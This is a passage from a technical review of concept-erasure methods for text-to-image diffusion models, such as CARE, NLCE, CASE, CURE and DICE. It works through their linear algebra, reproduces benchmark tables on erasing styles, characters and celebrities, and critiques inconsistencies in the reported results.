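When Snoopy and Mickey are erased together, CARE lowers Mickey's CLIP score from 26.57 to only 22.55, whereas AdaVD lowers it to 19.93. Upman and colleagues attribute such cases to targets that resemble one another or the retained concepts. They don't report a result for erasing Mickey alone, so the joint erasure may not be the cause. Adding SpongeBob as a third target left Mickey's score at 22.56, and Snoopy's stayed between 19.42 and 19.45 with one, two or three targets, so the targets seem to interfere with one another very little. A likelier explanation is that Mickey has more in common with the anchors than Snoopy does. CARE uses the same bank for every target and protects whatever Mickey shares with it.

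CARE's figures for preserving characters seem inconsistent. When CARE erased only Snoopy, FID was 7.42 for SpongeBob and 4.43 for Mickey, both better than AdaVD's. But in the paper's supplement, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about half as far as when he was a target himself, and Mickey's fell from 26.50 to 23.92. AdaVD left both scores almost unchanged. Such large drops are hard to reconcile with such low FIDs. It is even stranger that SpongeBob's score was 27.24 when CARE erased Mickey as well as Snoopy. One of the two sets of figures may contain an error, so the claim that CARE preserves characters better is uncertain until somebody repeats the test.

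### Choosing the anchors

The choice of anchors matters more than their number. Both erasure and preservation got worse when Upman and colleagues used closely related anchors instead of a bank kept separate from the target's identity. Bruce Lee's CLIP score rose from 17.19 to 22.88, and Tom Cruise's FID rose from 6.53 to 9.98.

Both can happen at once. In the example, suppose the anchor is, instead of Monet, a painter at $(4, 3)$, whose cosine with Van Gogh is 0.96. Hard projection then turns Van Gogh's vector into $(3.84, 2.88)$, which keeps 96% of its length, so the erasure fails. Monet's vector, which is no longer in the bank, becomes $(3.2, 2.4)$. It moves the same distance as it would under AdaVD, but in another direction.

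Unrelated anchors fail for a different reason. A bank of household objects, for example, would not contain the general form of a face, so CARE could not protect it. Upman and colleagues found that unrelated anchors mainly hurt preservation. A good bank must share the target's general structure but not its identity. This advice is hard to apply because they do not name the anchors they used.

The number of anchors made little difference. Two anchors gave a CLIP score of 17.96 and an FID of 6.13, and four gave 16.44 and 5.72, better than the default of six on both measures. These differences may be noise, since the test used only one target, one retained celebrity and one seed.

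The advice for methods that edit weights is almost the opposite. Li and colleagues' SPEED changes the weights only in directions at right angles to the retained embeddings, so retaining many concepts leaves few directions for the erasure. SPEED therefore first calculates how far each concept would move without protection, and retains only those that would move further than average. With a single target, these are the concepts whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the target's. When SPEED erased Van Gogh, this filter lowered the average FID for four other painters from 48.17 to 38.02, and Van Gogh's own CLIP score also fell, from 27.20 to 26.68. In *SELECT*, Zhang and colleagues likewise add the target's closest siblings to the list of concepts to retain, except the one used as its substitute.

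Close neighbours are less of a problem for a weight edit because, as with double projections, it can map the target fully to its substitute even when the remainder is short. CARE subtracts only what lies along its direction, so a short remainder means a small edit. CASE, covered in the next section, also has a constraint for retained concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, from October 2026, enforces margins on relative cosine similarities in cross-attention to limit the damage.

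### Dog breeds and flower species

Dog breeds are a harder test of preservation than artists such as Caravaggio and Warhol, because breeds resemble each other more closely. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, NLCE, automatically finds the target's nearest neighbours and protects them. It searches Wikipedia for titles with embeddings similar to the target's, drops abstract and obscure titles, and ranks the rest by how much their generated images resemble the target's. For the camellia, the list includes gardenia, peony and azalea.

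NLCE then works in three stages:

1. It estimates one subspace for the target and another for the neighbours, using singular value decomposition. It edits the key and value matrices to suppress the target's subspace, and adds back the part that overlaps with the neighbours'.
2. At each denoising step, it runs the network once to find where tokens related to the target still receive attention. It then runs the network again with less attention on those tokens in those places.
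3. Where that attention exceeds a threshold, it sets the image features to zero.

Shi and colleagues used 34 flower species and 94 dog breeds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws reliably. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the target, and the second is the classifier's accuracy on the other species or breeds. The unedited model scores 100 on both. GLoCE is an earlier method that tries to erase the target only in the region where it appears.

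| Target | UCE | AdaVD | GLoCE | NLCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 0 / 61.6 | 0 / 70.7 | 32 / 78.9 | 0 / 82.1 |
| Camellia | 32 / 58.2 | 60 / 69.9 | 92 / 78.6 | 12 / 84.2 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 4 / 49.1 | 0 / 60.7 | 84 / 74.5 | 16 / 79.1 |
| Bluetick hound | 0 / 56.7 | 0 / 60.8 | 28 / 73.6 | 0 / 75.9 |
| Ten flowers at once | 10.4 / 23.3 | 42.4 / 69.3 | 80.0 / 79.2 | 24.4 / 91.8 |
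| Ten breeds at once | 3.6 / 10.2 | 34.4 / 60.0 | 78.0 / 78.3 | 26.8 / 91.9 |

AdaVD hardly changed images of dogs when the target was Snoopy, but when it erases one breed, accuracy on the others falls by about 40 points. With NLCE, the drop is 16 to 24 points for a single target, which is a clear improvement, though the neighbours are still far from intact. Upman and colleagues did not test CARE on breeds, and their result with closely related anchors suggests that a bank of neighbouring breeds would block the erasure. NLCE can use close neighbours partly because its later stages suppress what the first leaves behind. On dogs, the second stage removed most of the remaining traces.

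Oddly, NLCE preserves other breeds better when it erases ten breeds than when it erases one. This is probably because, with several targets, it first checks which of them the prompt mentions or closely resembles and applies only the matching edits, so most prompts for other breeds trigger no edit. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues varied the strength of the neighbours' protection from 0.8 to 1.2, and accuracy on retained breeds stayed at 91.90%, which supports this explanation. The results for ten targets therefore reflect the detection of target names more than the geometry of neighbouring concepts.

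Erasing a concept tends to leave something that looks like a neighbouring concept. For example, after NLCE erased the Alpine sea holly, the classifier labelled the new images as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy. Hard projection has a similar effect in the two-dimensional example, where Van Gogh becomes $(3, 0)$ and points in exactly the same direction as Monet.

The automatic search for neighbours can also go wrong. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned a restaurant chain (Chi-Chi's), a former president of Singapore (Wee Kim Wee) and other titles that merely sound similar, and the erasure failed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead returned real breeds, such as the Pomeranian and the rough collie. NLCE is also slow for a method without training. Erasing ten concepts and generating ten images took 530 seconds on an A100 graphics card, compared with 30 seconds for AdaVD.

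NLCE was much less effective on styles. After NLCE erased Van Gogh, the language model GPT-5 still recognised his style in 55% of the images, down from 95%, and its accuracy on other artists was 97%. With AdaVD, GPT-5 recognised his style in 76% of the images, and its accuracy on other artists fell from 95% to 86%. Shi and colleagues left styles out of their test of the separate stages, arguing that a style has no location in the image and no clear set of neighbours.

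## Building the subspace from activations instead of text: CASE

Nearly all the edits described so far compute the target's direction from text, either as an embedding or as the value vector that a layer makes from that embedding. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) compute it from activations instead in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*. They released their method in May 2026 as PURE (Projection in U-Net Rendering for Erasure) and later renamed it CASE.

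### What a text embedding can miss

To remove Van Gogh's style, an editor usually starts from a few short anchors, such as "painting by Van Gogh". Users write longer prompts, which may ask for children running through a field of wildflowers in his style or a Paris street in his heavy impasto. Because the encoder mixes neighbouring words, these prompts may carry the style in directions that the short anchors never produced, and an edit built from those anchors does not remove them.

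An activation also depends on the partly generated image, so it reflects how the prompt affects the network at a particular step and place. Moon and colleagues argue that embeddings describe the prompt, whereas activations describe what the model is about to draw. If they are right, when two differently worded prompts lead to the same brushwork, their activations should be more similar than their embeddings.

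*CASteer* (2025) also takes its directions from activations. It runs the model on two prompts that differ only in one concept, such as "anime style", and averages each cross-attention layer's output over the image. During generation, it subtracts a multiple of the difference between the two averages from each layer's output at every step. CASE instead writes its edit into the weights, so generating an image takes no longer than with the original model.

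### A test with six anchors

Moon and colleagues tested the idea with linear classifiers. For a painter, they used six anchors: the name alone, and the name after "painting by", "art by", "artwork by", "picture by" and "style of". They built one subspace from the anchors' text embeddings and another from their activations, keeping enough directions in each to cover 95% of the variation. In each subspace, they trained a classifier to distinguish the target painter's anchors from the same phrases with nine other painters' names. They did the same for cartoon characters and celebrities.

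They then gave the classifiers longer, more natural prompts for the target. The table shows recall, the share of these prompts that a classifier assigned to the target.

| Subspace | Vectors used | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.120 |
| Activations | 6 | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.643 |
| Activations | 600 | 0.588 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.658 |

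Recall is about five times higher with activations than with text embeddings. Each anchor produces one text embedding but 100 activation vectors, from ten denoising steps for each of ten random starts. The middle row shows that having more vectors explains very little of the difference in recall.

Recall does not measure false alarms, however. A classifier that assigned every prompt to Van Gogh would have a recall of 1, and Moon and colleagues do not report how often the activation classifier mistakes a long Monet prompt for a Van Gogh one. The training data also contained nine times as many prompts for other concepts as for the target, and all of the prompts were short. A long prompt may differ so much from them in text space that the classifier assigns it to the larger group by default. If so, the text score partly measures sensitivity to length.

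Comparing two versions of CASE's edit gives more convincing evidence. When Moon and colleagues built the subspaces from text embeddings, a detector still found the target in 39.2% of images, compared with 13.9% when they built them from activations. Detection rates for retained concepts were almost the same, at 61.3% with text embeddings and 60.6% with activations.

### From activations to weights

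CASE needs a set of anchors for the target and another for the concepts to keep. For Van Gogh, the second set consists of the six phrases with nine other painters' names, 54 prompts in all. The method then works as follows:

1. Generate images from every anchor, using ten random starts and ten denoising steps. At each step, record the activation $h$ at every position in each cross-attention layer.
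2. Average the activations over all positions, which leaves one vector per layer for each anchor, start and step. In each layer, stack the target's 600 vectors as the rows of a matrix $H_F$ and the retained concepts' 5,400 vectors as the rows of $H_R$.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to each matrix. Keep the strongest directions that together cover 95% of the variation, as the columns of $V_F$ and $V_R$.
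4. Form the projectors $P_F = V_F V_F^\top$ and $P_R = V_R V_R^\top$.
5. Combine them into $E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$ and replace the layer's key and value matrices with $E W_K$ and $E W_V$.

When $E$ is applied to a vector $x$, the factor $I - P_R$ first removes the part of $x$ that lies in the retained subspace. $P_F$ then projects what is left onto the target's subspace, and $E$ subtracts the result from $x$. If $x$ lies in the retained subspace, then $(I - P_R)x = 0$ and $Ex = x$, so the edit doesn't change it.

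The whole procedure takes about a minute on one graphics card, but it needs several denoising steps. With a single step, the target still appeared in 74.1% of images, so the edit had practically no effect. The latent is still pure noise at that point, and the target's average activation may lie almost entirely within the retained subspace, which would make $E$ close to the identity. Using one random start instead of ten lowered detection of the target from 13.9% to 8.8%, but it also lowered detection of retained concepts from 60.6% to 53.1%. Averaging over starts apparently helps to separate the concept from the incidental features of a single image.

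### What happens to Van Gogh and Monet

In the two-dimensional example, the target is Van Gogh, $(3, 4)$, and the retained concept is Monet, $(5, 0)$. The unit vector for Van Gogh is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the edit is

$$E = I - \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.48 \\ 0 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Monet's vector stays at $(5, 0)$. Van Gogh's becomes $(1.08, 1.44)$, which is 0.36 times $(3, 4)$, so it keeps its direction and loses 64% of its length.

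The factor 0.36 is the squared cosine between the two painters. For any single target direction $f$ of length 1,

$$Ef = f - f\,f^\top(I - P_R)f = \|P_R f\|^2\, f$$

so the fraction that survives equals the share of the target's squared length that lies in the retained subspace. A painter who has much in common with the retained painters therefore keeps much of his style. Hard projection in CARE also protects Monet, but it turns Van Gogh into $(3, 0)$, a longer vector with none of his own traits. CASE leaves a shorter vector in which his own traits and the shared ones are still mixed in the original proportions.

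Applying the same edit twice would shrink Van Gogh's vector to 0.13 of its original length without moving Monet's, and further repetitions would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. But they would also move unlisted concepts further from their original positions. An unlisted painter at $(0, 5)$ moves to $(-2.4, 1.8)$ after one application and approaches $(-3.75, 0)$ after many. Leaving the erasure incomplete therefore does less damage to unlisted concepts.

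Even the protection of listed painters is approximate in a real model. The retained subspace covers only 95% of the variation in activations averaged over the whole image, so an activation on one petal in a Monet painting may lie outside it.

### Why the edit works on values, and what it does to keys

CASE estimates its directions from activations but edits weights. For the values, there is a simple link between the two. If a position gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, the edited activation is

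$$h' = \sum_j a_j\,(E v_j) = E\sum_j a_j v_j = E h$$

Multiplying the value matrix by $E$ therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying the activation by $E$, as long as the attention weights stay fixed.

This equation assumes the layer has a single attention head. With several heads, a full matrix $E$ can move part of one head's value into another head's section of the vector, where different attention weights apply. The result equals $Eh$ only if $E$ keeps the heads separate or all heads have the same attention weights.

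The edit to the keys has no comparable justification, because an activation is a mixture of values and contains no keys. Keys and values come from separately learned matrices, so a direction that represents Van Gogh's brushwork among the values may represent something unrelated among the keys. This is possible even though $E$, as Moon and colleagues explain, has the right dimensions to multiply both matrices from the left.

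A change of coordinates makes the problem clear. For any invertible matrix $R$ acting within one head,

$$q \cdot k = (R^{-\top}q) \cdot (Rk)$$

so one could rewrite the query and key matrices with $R$ and get a model that produces exactly the same images. The activations, and hence $E$, would also be the same. But $E$ would now act on $Rk$ instead of $k$ and would change the attention differently. Its effect on the keys depends on coordinates that have no bearing on the pictures, and only an experiment can show whether it helps.

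Other work gives little reason to edit keys. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the keys of a cat prompt and a dog prompt in FLUX, the image changed little, whereas swapping the values changed the animal. In their erasure test, the main effect of editing keys as well as values was to damage other concepts. Running CASE with only the value edit would show whether the key edit contributes anything. Leaving the keys unedited would also bring CASE closer to its assumption that attention is fixed, although edits in earlier layers would still change the queries.

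### CURE, the same formula in text space

CASE takes its formula and its choice of which weights to edit from *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025). CURE applies singular value decomposition to the token embeddings of the target and retained concepts, and multiplies the resulting operator into the weights from the right, as $W_K[I - P_f(I - P_r)]$ and likewise for $W_V$. The edit therefore acts on the embedding before it becomes a key or a value, and since keys and values are computed from the same embedding, it is reasonable to edit both weights. CASE still edits both, although this reason no longer applies in the activation space it uses.

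CURE also weights the directions. If a direction accounts for a share $r$ of the total squared singular values, its weight in the projector is

$$\frac{\alpha r}{(\alpha - 1)r + 1}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ for styles. A direction with 90% of the total gets a weight of 0.95, and one with 10% gets 0.18, so most of the weaker direction survives. A larger $\alpha$ brings the weights closer to 1 and erases more. The weighting also applies to the retained concepts, which means that CURE no longer leaves them exactly unchanged.

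An edit takes about two seconds. Das Biswas and colleagues' own test used 20 prompts per artist and had the language model GPT-4o identify the style. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the original images, 30% after CURE and 95% after UCE. Its accuracy on other artists fell only from 95% to 94% after CURE.

### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with CASE, provides a much larger set of prompts. It covers ten painters, ten characters, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. For each target, a language model first lists things that might appear in a picture of it, such as settings, clothing and gestures, and then writes about 10,000 prompts that each combine up to three of them.

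Moon, Jun and colleagues erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The concepts were three painters (Van Gogh, Picasso and Frida Kahlo), three characters (Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear) and three celebrities (Emma Watson, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift). In the table, "target" is the share of images in which a detector found the erased concept, and "kept" is the average detection rate for the other nine concepts in the category when the prompt included them.

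| | Style: target | Style: kept | Characters: target | Characters: kept | Celebrities: target | Celebrities: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.663 | 0.685 | 0.621 |
| UCE | 0.372 | 0.140 | 0.011 | 0.482 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| CURE | 0.427 | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.583 | 0.482 | 0.589 |
| AdaVD | 0.347 | 0.637 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.606 |
| MACE | 0.189 | 0.454 | 0.029 | 0.337 | 0.001 | 0.341 |
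| Receler | 0.033 | 0.287 | 0.006 | 0.152 | 0.020 | 0.399 |
| CASE | 0.207 | 0.601 | 0.077 | 0.598 | 0.102 | 0.607 |

For styles, CASE removes considerably more of the target than AdaVD, with little loss of retention. MACE and Receler remove even more, but they damage the other painters' styles much more. For characters, AdaVD is better than CASE at both erasure and retention. For celebrities, AdaVD erases the target completely and matches CASE's retention. But against prompts designed to get around an edit, CASE is more robust than AdaVD and CURE in all three categories, and more robust than UCE for styles.

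The retention scores somewhat favour CASE because its list of concepts to keep contains exactly the nine painters in the test. AdaVD matches the unedited model without such a list.

UCE's retention of 0.140 for styles seems inconsistent with other results. In Das Biswas and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's accuracy on other artists was 98% after UCE, and Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of about one point. UCE also erased Van Gogh less than CURE did in Das Biswas and colleagues' test but more in this one, where detection fell to 0.242 with UCE and 0.464 with CURE. The prompts and detectors differ, and UCE depends heavily on its substitute and its list of concepts to keep, so its scores here may reflect the settings more than the method.

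### Why styles are harder to erase than characters

AdaVD, which subtracts the target's direction from the value vectors, leaves 53% of the original detections for styles but only 4% for characters. Part of this gap could come from the detectors.

For celebrities, the benchmark uses a face-recognition program with a stated accuracy of 98%. For styles and characters, it uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model compares an image from the edited generator with three from the unedited one, all made from the same prompt, and judges whether the edited image matches most of the target's features. When Moon, Lee and colleagues tested the model on labelled images, it recognised 82.5% of styles and 83.2% of characters, with false alarms in 4.7% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

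Errors of this size cannot produce the gap. If the detector finds 82.5% of genuine cases and has a 4.7% false-alarm rate, AdaVD's score of 0.347 corresponds to a true share of

$$\frac{0.347 - 0.047}{0.825 - 0.047} = 0.39$$

and the unedited model's 0.655 corresponds to 0.78. AdaVD would still leave half of the style in place. But the check on styles used five broad movements, such as Impressionism and Ukiyo-e, and no individual painters. Telling Monet from Renoir is harder than telling Impressionism from Ukiyo-e, and the error rates for single painters may be much higher.

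The prompts create another difficulty. The language model that supplies a painter's attributes is instructed to list recurring subjects and avoid techniques such as brushwork, so the prompts tend to combine the painter's name with things he might have painted. One has Édouard Manet sitting at an outdoor café, which describes a picture of the man as much as his style. Since the three comparison images come from the same prompt, they share the subject as well as the style. An edited picture that has lost Van Gogh's strokes but kept the wildflowers may still match most of their features, whereas one that has lost Mickey Mouse has almost nothing left for the detector to match. This would inflate the style scores most for methods that leave the subject intact, as AdaVD does.

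Some of the gap is nevertheless real, because two quite different measures show that AdaVD hardly removes Picasso's style. Its score for Picasso is 0.518, compared with 0.585 before editing, while its scores for Van Gogh and Kahlo are 0.189 and 0.335. In Wang and colleagues' original test, Picasso's CLIP score also fell only about half as far as Van Gogh's.

The most likely reason is that a character depends mostly on its name, whereas a style is spread across the prompt. UCE and AdaVD both represent a target by the last token of its name, and both remove characters much more fully than styles. SLD, which alters the guidance and so the whole noise prediction, does not show this gap. In the benchmark's original results, averaged over ten targets per category, SLD left styles in 21.3% of images and characters in 34.9%. CASE falls between these methods, leaving 32% of the original detections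 for styles and 9% for characters. The pattern is suggestive, but the methods differ in many other ways, and CURE is about equally weak on every category.

### What else changes when a concept goes

Moon, Lee and colleagues also measured whether an edited model still draws the rest of the prompt. They listed the physical things each prompt mentioned, apart from the target, and asked a vision-language model whether each one appeared in the image. For prompts about painters, the unedited model included 57.0% of these things. The share rose to 60.1% with UCE and fell to 50.6% with Receler. The researchers suggest that the target competes with the other items in the prompt, so removing it can make the others easier to draw. Erasing a style can therefore leave the content intact, although thorough erasure often damages it.

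Erasing a concept can also remove a simple attribute, such as colour, that other concepts share. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten images. After Pikachu was erased, the number was six with UCE, two with ESD and one with Receler, and MACE drew bananas in the wrong colour. Ten images is a small sample, but the shared colour is a plausible explanation, because a banana has little else in common with Pikachu.

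### Changing the anchors

Moon, Jun and colleagues used Pikachu to test how the two kinds of subspace respond to different anchors. They first increased the number of concepts to keep from none to 30, with six prompts for each.

| Retained prompts | Target detected, text | Target detected, activations |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.469 | 0.139 |
| 180 | 0.559 | 0.221 |

With no retained prompts, both versions erased Pikachu almost completely but severely damaged other characters. $E$ is then $I - P_F$, which removes everything in the target's activations, including whatever they share with every other picture. As the list of retained prompts grows, the retained subspace grows too, and so does the share $\|P_R f\|^2$ of the target that survives. The text version loses its effect with far fewer retained prompts, which suggests that Pikachu's text embeddings lie closer to the span of other characters'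 embeddings than his activations lie to the span of their activations.

Retention stopped improving at around 54 prompts. For the longer lists, Moon and colleagues drew characters from a separate collection of 50 but still tested on the original nine. If the nine were not in that collection, the stable retention means that CASE also protects some characters not on the list.

A second experiment replaced the six short phrases with natural prompts from the benchmark. Six of these lowered detection with the text version from 0.469 to 0.251, so a good part of its weakness comes from the wording of the anchors. With 50 prompts, detection fell further, to 0.163, but retention also fell, from 0.520 to 0.441. The activation version already erased well with six prompts, and using 50 raised its retention from 0.531 to 0.607. Longer prompts mention many things besides Pikachu, and text embeddings seem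 to add them to the target's subspace, while activations average them out.

The natural anchors come from the same language model and instructions as the test prompts, which makes the test easier than real use. Both experiments also target a character, so they don't show whether adding more natural prompts would help the subspace isolate a painter's style. Those prompts would often contain the painter's usual subjects. If nearly every anchor includes a wheat field, CASE removes the field along with the style, as it would remove the women with Kirchner's.

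### Many styles at once, SDXL and FLUX

Moon and colleagues also erased up to 100 styles at once. Each cell lists the CLIP score for the erased styles, followed by the score for the retained styles.

| Styles erased | UCE | CURE | AdaVD | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.71 / 25.40 | 21.18 / 25.70 | 14.41 / 17.16 | 16.16 / 25.11 |
| 10 | 21.63 / 23.68 | 25.64 / 25.76 | 16.65 / 17.13 | 17.16 / 24.30 |
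| 50 | 17.47 / 18.74 | 26.27 / 25.76 | 15.84 / 16.88 | 16.93 / 21.56 |
| 100 | 16.07 / 17.27 | 26.38 / 25.70 | 15.80 / 16.87 | 16.28 / 19.59 |

CASE separates erased from retained styles best at every size, but the difference shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.3. Nearly all of this decrease comes from damage to the retained styles, presumably because the target's subspace grows until it includes much of what painters have in common.

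CURE fails in the opposite way and erases almost nothing once there are ten targets. This is probably because each direction's weight depends on its share of the total, so every added target reduces the weight of the others. If 100 directions had equal shares, each would get a weight of only 0.02.

AdaVD's scores look wrong. The styles it was meant to keep score about 17 whether it erases one style or 100, although in the benchmark it left other painters as recognisable as in the unedited model. Damage that hardly depends on the number of targets suggests a problem with the set-up, so the table is poor evidence about AdaVD.

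Moon and colleagues also applied CASE to SDXL and FLUX. The algebra is the same in SDXL, but the target's subspace may need to be larger, because Bae and colleagues had to remove a greater share of channels in SDXL to suppress a concept.

FLUX is a harder fit. Its attention layers compute separate keys and values for text and image and then join them, as Zhou and colleagues set out, so a position's activation is the sum of a text part and an image part:

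$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j v_j$$

Multiplying the text's value matrix by $E$ changes only the first sum, so the result is no longer $Eh$, even for a single head with fixed attention. Any trace of Van Gogh already in the image features still passes through the second sum. Editing the image's values too would reach that trace, but it ruined the pictures when Zhou and colleagues tried it with their own method. Activations do have one advantage in FLUX, whose T5 encoder spreads a concept over many tokens. An activation adds up the tokens' contributions, so an editor doesn't have to decide which tokens carry the style.

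## Separating an artist's style from the subject with contrasting images: DICE

CASE builds its subspace from whatever pictures in Van Gogh's style have in common, which may include wheat fields as well as brushwork. Comparing them with other pictures could help to separate style from content. Features shared by one painter's pictures of different subjects probably belong to the style, while those shared by different painters' pictures of the same subject probably belong to the content. Zhang, Zhang and Liu, who had also worked on SELECT, used this reasoning in *DICE* (first posted in February 2026), a method for erasing artists' styles.

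DICE argues that a model cannot learn what counts as style from a single prompt or image. In one Van Gogh painting of a sunflower, for example, the yellow could be part of the painter's style or of the flower. DICE therefore compares the features of contrasting generated images. Concept algebra relied on a similar contrast between prompts, and research on identifiability explains why.

*SplitFlux* separates content from style in FLUX using a single image, so not every method needs a second, contrasting image. It relies instead on knowledge of the network's structure, fine-tuning a group of blocks in which the early ones mainly control content and the later ones mainly control style.

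### Three pictures and a matching step

If a user asks for "A flower in the style of Van Gogh", DICE adds two prompts, "A road in the style of Van Gogh" and "A flower in the style of Monet". It runs the model on all three and records the image features in the U-Net's first block, where each patch of the picture has a vector of 320 numbers.

The pictures don't line up, even when they start from the same noise. A petal in the Van Gogh flower may sit where Monet's flower has only background, and comparing the two would confuse a difference in layout with a difference in style. DICE therefore matches patches by their features. For each patch $a_i$ of the Van Gogh flower, it finds the patch $p_j$ of the Van Gogh road with the highest cosine similarity:

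$$j^*(i) = \arg\max_j \frac{a_i \cdot p_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|p_j\|}$$

It then places that patch in row $i$ of a new matrix, and does the same with the Monet flower. Several patches of one picture can share a match, and others may have no match. In Zhang and colleagues' example images, leaving out this step produced blurry areas of colour and distorted structures.

Matching may also hide some of the difference that DICE is meant to find. Cosine similarity depends on every feature, including texture, so a thickly painted Van Gogh petal will tend to match the most thickly painted part of the Monet. This makes the two painters' styles look more alike than they are.

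### From a ratio to an eigenvalue problem

Let $F_A$ contain the patches of the Van Gogh flower as its rows, with $F_P$ and $F_N$ containing the matched patches of the Van Gogh road and the Monet flower. After subtracting each feature's average, one can compute the covariance matrices

$$\Sigma_{AP} = \frac{F_A^\top F_P}{n-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{AN} = \frac{F_A^\top F_N}{n-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{AA} = \frac{F_A^\top F_A}{n-1}$$

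where $n$ is the number of patches. For a direction $u$, the vector $\Sigma_{PA}u$ lists how the flower's component along $u$ varies together with each feature of the road. Its squared length is $u^\top\Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}u$, which is large when the two Van Gogh pictures share what $u$ measures. DICE looks for directions that maximise

$$\rho(u) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{AP}\Sigma_{PA}\,u}{u^\top\left(\Sigma_{AA} + \lambda\,\Sigma_{AN}\Sigma_{NA}\right)u}$$

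The numerator is larger for directions that capture features shared across the style. In the denominator, $\Sigma_{AA}$ keeps a direction from scoring highly just because its features vary a lot, and the other term penalises features that the two flowers share. The editor sets the strength of this penalty with $\lambda$.

Write $M$ for the matrix in the numerator and $C$ for the one in the denominator. Multiplying $u$ by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so we can fix $u^\top C u = 1$ and maximise $u^\top M u$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\rho$ for the constraint, the derivative is zero when

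$$2Mu - 2\rho\,Cu = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Mu = \rho\,Cu$$

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve. Multiplying both sides by $u^\top$ gives $u^\top M u = \rho$, so each eigenvalue is the score of its eigenvector. Zhang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to $C$ to make it invertible, and keep the $r$ eigenvectors with the highest scores as the style subspace.

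In an invented example, images have only two features, texture and colour, which vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The covariance of texture is 0.9 between the two Van Gogh pictures but only 0.1 between the two flowers. The covariance of colour is 0.8 between the Van Gogh pictures and 0.7 between the flowers, perhaps because both flowers are yellow.

| | Squared agreement across style | Squared agreement across content | Score with λ = 1 |
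|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 / 1.01 = 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 / 1.49 = 0.43 |

Without the penalty, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.64. The penalty widens the gap between texture and colour but does not exclude colour. If DICE selects two directions, it removes both texture and colour.

### What the third picture decides

The choice of Monet also affects what counts as Van Gogh's style. If both painters use visible strokes, the two flowers share them, and DICE penalises the strokes as though they were content. If the contrasting image were a photograph of a flower, the same strokes would count as style. Neither choice is wrong, but a picture erased using the Monet may still look like an Impressionist painting, while one erased using the photograph may look more like a photograph.

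Three contrasting images can separate an artist's style from a subject that the user named, but not from a subject that nearly always appears with that artist. For example, if the model adds a woman to both a flower and a road in Kirchner's style, but not to a flower in Monet's, the ratio is high for the woman, just as it would be for a feature of Kirchner's style.

The penalty's strength also depends on the scale of the features. The numerator and the penalty contain squared covariances, while $\Sigma_{AA}$ contains unsquared ones, so doubling every feature makes the penalty four times as large relative to $\Sigma_{AA}$. Canonical correlation analysis, the classical method that DICE adapts, avoids this by also dividing by the variance of the second set of features. Zhang and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ throughout, so the penalty could be strong in one layer and weak in another.

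### The edit to self-attention

Most of the methods described so far act where the text enters the network. DICE edits self-attention, which works only on image features, so it doesn't matter which token brought the style in. This is a sensible choice if style is spread across the prompt. Zhang and colleagues treat keys and values as carrying texture and colour, and queries as carrying layout. If the columns of $U_s$ are the style directions, the edit to the keys and values is

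$$K' = K - \gamma\,K U_s U_s^\top, \qquad V' = V - \gamma\,V U_s U_s^\top$$

Removing texture can also blur the edges of objects. To compensate, DICE solves the same eigenvalue problem with the reward and the penalty swapped, using features from the U-Net's last block. This gives content directions $U_c$, which it uses to strengthen the queries:

$$Q' = Q + \gamma_q\,Q U_c U_c^\top$$

with $\gamma_q = 0.25$. The two sets of directions need not be separate. In the example, colour scores $0.49/1.64 = 0.30$ for content and texture almost zero, so colour comes first among the content directions and second among the style directions. DICE could then remove colour from the keys and values while adding it to the queries.

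Editing the keys may also affect layout, because the keys help produce the self-attention maps, and Liu and colleagues found that these maps contain mostly layout and outline information.

### Are the eigenvectors orthonormal?

The formula $U_s U_s^\top$ gives an orthogonal projection only if the style directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The eigenvectors of a generalized problem usually don't meet this condition, because they satisfy $u_i^\top C u_j = 0$ instead of $u_i^\top u_j = 0$ and are scaled so that $u^\top C u = 1$ instead of $u^\top u = 1$. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a step that corrects this, although their code may include one.

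In the example, the squared length of the texture direction is $1/1.01$ and that of the colour direction is $1/1.49$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the formula removes 99% of the texture and 67% of the colour. This difference might be useful, because the formula removes less of whatever the two flowers share. But the effect also depends on the variance. With no penalty, a feature with a variance of 4 would lose only a quarter of its component, while a feature with a variance of 0.25 would have four times its component subtracted and end up at −3 times its original value. If the directions also overlap, the formula subtracts their common part more than once. AdaVD avoids this error with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which would also fix the problem here.

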